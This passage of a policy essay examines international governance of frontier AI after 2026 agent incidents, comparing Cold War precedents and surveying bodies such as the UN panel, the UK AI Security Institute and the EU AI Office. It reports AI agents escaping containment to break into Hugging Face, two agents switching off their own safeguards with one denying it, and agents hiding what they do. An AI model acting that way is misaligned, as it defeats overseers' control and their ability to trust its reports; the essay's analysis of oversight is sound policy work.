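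But a simulation of a known attack is an easy test, and the new monitoring did not prevent the September escape. Two OpenAI agents have since switched off their own safeguards during ordinary programming work, and one denied it when researchers asked. OpenAI admits it has no satisfactory explanation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the METR and Redwood investigators think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Computer security will probably take years to catch up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

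Even if LeCun is right about the cause, rules might still be needed. Suppose, using invented figures, that better isolation costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious escape from 10% to 2%. If an escape costs the developer $200 million, isolation saves it only $16 million a year on average, so the developer won't buy it. If the escape also costs other people $800 million, the total saving is $80 million a year, which is more than isolation costs. A national law could make the developer pay for the damage it causes at home, but victims in other countries would find it harder to collect.

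Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, thinks basic precautions could have prevented some of the breaches, but he still wants the international body. He compares it to air accident investigation, which lets the whole industry learn from each accident. He says countries could share reports without all adopting the same regulations. The comparison with air accidents is probably the best answer to LeCun, because most of them are engineering or human failures too.

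### Cooperation or rivalry after a larger shock

If small incidents produce little, a larger one might do more, but it could also push governments apart. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI is more entangled in geopolitical tensions than climate change is. The Cold War offers examples of both outcomes.

| Shock | What it showed the rivals | What followed |
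|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | One side had a decisive weapon | An American plan for international control failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Sputnik, 1957 | The other side could lead in rocketry | The United States spent far more on missiles and space |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Both could be destroyed by mistake | A hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year |
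| Chernobyl, 1986 | An accident could spread across borders | A binding treaty on reporting nuclear accidents within five months |

In these four cases, rivals competed harder when an event showed what a technology could do for its owner, and cooperated when an event showed that the owner might lose control of it. The pattern is plausible, but four hand-picked cases are weak evidence for it.

The Hugging Face attack is a reason to want containment standards, because OpenAI's agents escaped. But the agents also broke into a well-defended company without seeing its source code, and an intelligence agency might well want agents that can do that. A much larger incident would probably be just as ambiguous.

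The response to an AI incident will therefore depend heavily on who gets the blame. In October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, far more than any of the AI incidents is known to have cost. At first there was no evidence that the thieves had used AI, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), but Binance later listed compromised AI tools among the ways they got in. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, according to Shinde's *Binance heist puts focus on rising cyberattacks by nation-state actors* (2026). If an AI agent caused a loss like this and Washington blamed a hostile government, Americans would be more likely to demand sanctions and stronger defences than a joint inspectorate.

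The first days after a serious AI incident would be the most dangerous. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified itself on 21 July. Those five days of uncertainty did little harm. If agents had shut down a power grid during a dispute over Taiwan, one side might have retaliated before the developer found the cause in its logs. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help if officials use it before they are sure who is responsible.

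### The objection to waiting

Waiting for a disaster to make strong rules possible is dangerous, because the disaster could be far worse than anything the rules would later prevent. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The incidents since July suggest there will be more small ones, but nobody can be sure that the next one will be small.

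Acting early has risks too. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, warns that a few Silicon Valley companies could set the standards and "pull up the ladder behind them". He also thinks the probabilities people quote for human extinction are guesses presented as measurements. His worry about standards is reasonable, since large banks captured Basel II. It is a reason to include smaller companies and independent experts in the talks, but not to postpone the talks until after a disaster, when governments would have less time to listen.

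After Chernobyl, governments agreed on the reporting treaty in five months, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985, the year before the explosion. A voluntary registry of AI incidents could prepare the way for a treaty in the same way. If developers and a few willing governments settled now what to report, how quickly and to whom, negotiators would have a tested text to make binding after a larger accident.

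## Which expert staffs exist for frontier AI

The IAEA could publish its guidelines on reporting accidents a year before Chernobyl because it already had staff who understood reactors. Frontier AI has seven expert bodies that might do similar groundwork. The international ones, except the EU's, have no right to examine a model. The two national centres that test models before release depend on companies' cooperation, and the White House interfered with both in 2026.

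| Body | Legal basis | Size and money | Access to models | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | 40 outside experts and a support office | None by right | A majority of UN members |
| International AI Safety Report | A request from a 2023 summit | Over 100 contributors and a secretariat | None of its own | Britain, which hosts the secretariat |
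| OECD AI unit | Part of a treaty organisation | Paid through the OECD | Company questionnaires only | OECD members |
| Network of national institutes | None | Members' own staff | Only through members | Members, by leaving |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Early but voluntary | British ministers |
| US testing centre | Part of a ministry | $10 million a year | Early but voluntary | The administration |
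| EU AI Office | EU law | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand it | EU lawmakers |

### Panels that rely on other people's evidence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel writes annual reports, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter briefs on new issues. Its mandate excludes military uses, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres told its first meeting in March 2026 that the mandate was "intentionally broad" (Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

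The Panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026 and summarised in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. The Panel found that the attack combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, which researchers had long thought could together lead to a loss of control. The immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected, but the Panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Though it did not predict a severe loss of control, the Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility at the UN.

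The brief appeared exactly two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. The Panel can work this fast partly because nobody at the UN has to approve its findings, whereas governments must approve the summaries of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, line by line.

The permanent staff who support the Panel have much less freedom. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates them, and some come from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. The United Nations describes their role as "enabling", which means logistics, administration and substantive help when the Panel asks for it. If anyone widens this mandate, it will probably be the experts, who have other jobs and serve three-year terms.

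The Panel cannot require a company to hand over a model or its logs. Guterres has encouraged laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), but they can decline. No single government can veto the Panel, since the General Assembly votes by majority. The United States could still put financial pressure on it, because it owes a larger share of the UN's regular budget than any other country.

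The International AI Safety Report is older, requested by governments at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Bengio chairs it too. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which came out in February 2026. They review existing research and do not test models for the report. The UK institute provides the secretariat, so a British minister could end that support without asking the other governments.

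The OECD's AI unit has a firmer legal basis, because it belongs to an organisation with a treaty and a permanent secretariat. Its staff support the AI principles that members adopted in 2019, track AI incidents and run the G7's questionnaire for developers. They work largely from press reports and what companies choose to tell them. OECD members normally decide by consensus, so a single government could block a proposal to let the staff inspect laboratories.

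National testing bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as founding members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name the AI Security Institute used in February 2026 when it published the network's reflections on how to evaluate AI. The members run joint tests and compare methods, but they have no treaty. The network's work is limited to what its members' staff have the money and models to do.

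### London has the money, Washington the models

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million (nearly $90 million) per financial year. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources.

Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name since 2023. The official statement accompanying the 2026 spending law gives it "up to $10,000,000", as quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

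Many comparisons put the American budget at $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that this includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The loan was awarded in July 2024. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) gives a total of $13.8 million for two departments, and MeriTalk reports that $10 million of it was for the AI centre. The UK institute therefore has about six times CAISI's budget if the loan is included, and almost nine times if it is not.

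This gap will probably grow. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spreads the money over three years, the institute will have about £106 million a year. A bill in Congress would give the American centre $20 million a year and write its role into law. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

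American developers produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers produced one, according to a Stanford count cited by Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

CAISSI has had good access to frontier models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released, according to CAISI (the centre's previous name). Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could see what the models could do. Its agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

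The US centre has much less independence. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By October there was a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre still had no permanent leader.

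Some people think moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. This is plausible, because the centre's formal position has not given it much influence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models the government blocked this year, only days before the model went offline. The results apparently had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

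But even if the centre gains more influence in Washington, it can't inform other governments while it publishes nothing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but that too was unreleased when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

### How the UK institute lost early access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched its model Mythos 5.1 without first letting the UK institute test it, although American bodies had received the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States.

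Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The so-called block was therefore a request, not a legal order, and its extent is unclear. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Still, the same administration had halted two of Anthropic's models in June, so companies had good reason to treat its requests as instructions.

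On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

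The episode shows that a staff can depend on a government that does not pay for it. Britain funds the institute generously, but the United States can cut off its access to what it studies. The IAEA also relied on American help in North Korea, but it could invoke a treaty right to ask for access. The British testers had no such right, so a minister had to lobby for them.

But the institute may have had some bargaining power. Developers use its findings to fix their models before release, and they lose those findings when it is shut out. This may help explain why the wider restriction lasted only a few weeks, though diplomacy could explain that equally well.

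### The office that can demand a model

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, can use the AI Act to require documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and demand access to them, including their source code. The office does not have to rely on developers' goodwill, because those that refuse risk a fine. Removing these powers would require a change in EU law, so the White House cannot do it by asking companies to stop cooperating.

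The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers and policy officials, and only some worked on the most capable models. The Office is also part of the European Commission, whose political leaders would have to weigh a fine on an American company against the risk of American tariffs. It could easily leave its powers unused, as the IAEA did for years with special inspections.

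### Why bank supervisors had it easier

A former OECD chief of staff argues in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee works because it brings together officials with roughly the same mandate and responsibilities. AI has no equivalent. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries can't investigate or punish companies.

Agreement in Basel was useful because governments could impose the capital ratio on their banks. Most members of the testing network, the possible counterparts for AI, lack that power. If the network agreed on a safety test, neither the UK institute nor the American centre could make a developer run it.

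China is a particularly difficult case because it has no central body for AI safety, and several ministries and agencies share the oversight of AI companies. Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that many of the country's best technical experts work in private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access to advanced models or inspect a company's internal logs. An American official who wanted to discuss test results might therefore not find a Chinese counterpart with both authority and technical knowledge.

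A lack of counterparts probably slows agreement, because governments must create the national offices before those offices can agree on anything. Having counterparts would not be enough, though, since the Basel supervisors had them and their talks on country risk were still inconclusive.

The IPS Journal article proposes an independent technical body, citing the one that serves the OECD's convention against bribery. The OECD body assesses each country, and members approve the assessments by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block its own, unlike an accused government under the old GATT.

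Companies' control of information is a harder problem for staff whose influence depends on their knowledge. AI testers know more than most governments but less than the developers, who decide which version of a model to share and for how long. An IAEA inspector could take dust samples from a nuclear plant and discover something the operator had concealed. AI testers can find dangerous behaviour in a model they are given, but they have no similar way to discover one that the company hasn't mentioned.

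Voluntary access also affects what testers can afford to publish. Suppose testing costs a developer $5 million in delay and finds flaws that would have cost it $20 million after release. The developer gains $15 million and will invite the testers back. But if the testers also publish a critical report that costs the developer $30 million in sales, it ends up $15 million worse off than if it had refused. Testers who want to see the next model therefore have a reason to give their advice in private. A fine of more than $15 million for refusing access would remove the developer's incentive to refuse. (These figures are invented.)

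*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. One reason may be that an institute that depends on companies' permission takes a risk if it calls for rules they oppose.

The bodies also compete with one another, and more are coming. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). In the United States, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is developing its own system for reporting incidents. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September, many members said the Council's work should not intrude on that of other UN agencies. Having so many bodies allows a government that dislikes one assessment to wait for another.

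Competition matters less where the same people work for several bodies. Bengio leads both the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report, and sits on the UK institute's advisory board. His overlapping roles make the three more likely to agree, but also make it easier for critics to dismiss their agreement as one man's opinion.

### The case that scarce skills bring influence

The opposing view is that so few people can evaluate a frontier model that governments will have to listen to them. The UN Panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* adds that these countries can't take a meaningful part in governing those models. Even the United States finds it hard to recruit evaluators, because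 private companies pay much more. A government with no testers of its own may accept a foreign institute's judgement because it has no other independent one.

The UK institute has produced results that governments could not easily get elsewhere. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute but none found by the American centre. This may understate the American work, since the centre does some of its testing in classified settings.

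The institute has influence at home too. On 30 November 2026 it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which its directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee that day, including the directors' view, which they called highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

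The institute's staff clearly shaped how Burnham, as head of government, described the problem. This is the easiest kind of influence to achieve, and it needs no legal power. But Burnham had wanted to broker a global agreement since at least September, so the letter probably strengthened a view he already held. Changing the mind of a government that did not fund the institute would be better evidence of influence. The institute's skills would also lose much of their value if it stopped receiving the newest models.

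### What a wider mandate would look like first

The UK institute's role is growing. It published its first trends report in December 2025, which the government said was not intended to make policy recommendations. Less than a year later, the institute was preparing details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham was also opening its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

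This is not yet good evidence that the staff widened their own mandate. Burnham announced the standards and asked the institute to publish its letter. Unless an earlier paper shows that the staff had proposed the standards before he wanted them, this case looks more like the growth of the Basel secretariat, which Volcker initiated. Bigger budgets don't prove much either, because governments set them.

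A staff-led expansion would more likely begin with a task that needs nobody's permission. The UN Panel could examine every serious AI incident, send the developer the same questions each time, and publish which companies answered. Its mandate already allows briefs on emerging issues, so objecting governments would need a General Assembly majority to stop it. The IAEA's staff began expanding its role in much the same way in the 1990s.

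The Panel could only embarrass a company that ignored its questions, while the AI Office could fine it, so the Office's first demand for access to a model against the developer's wishes would matter more. It would matter most if the company was still using the model only internally and European customers could not yet buy it. The developer would probably argue that the AI Act does not cover such models, and the EU's courts would then have to decide how much the Office can inspect.
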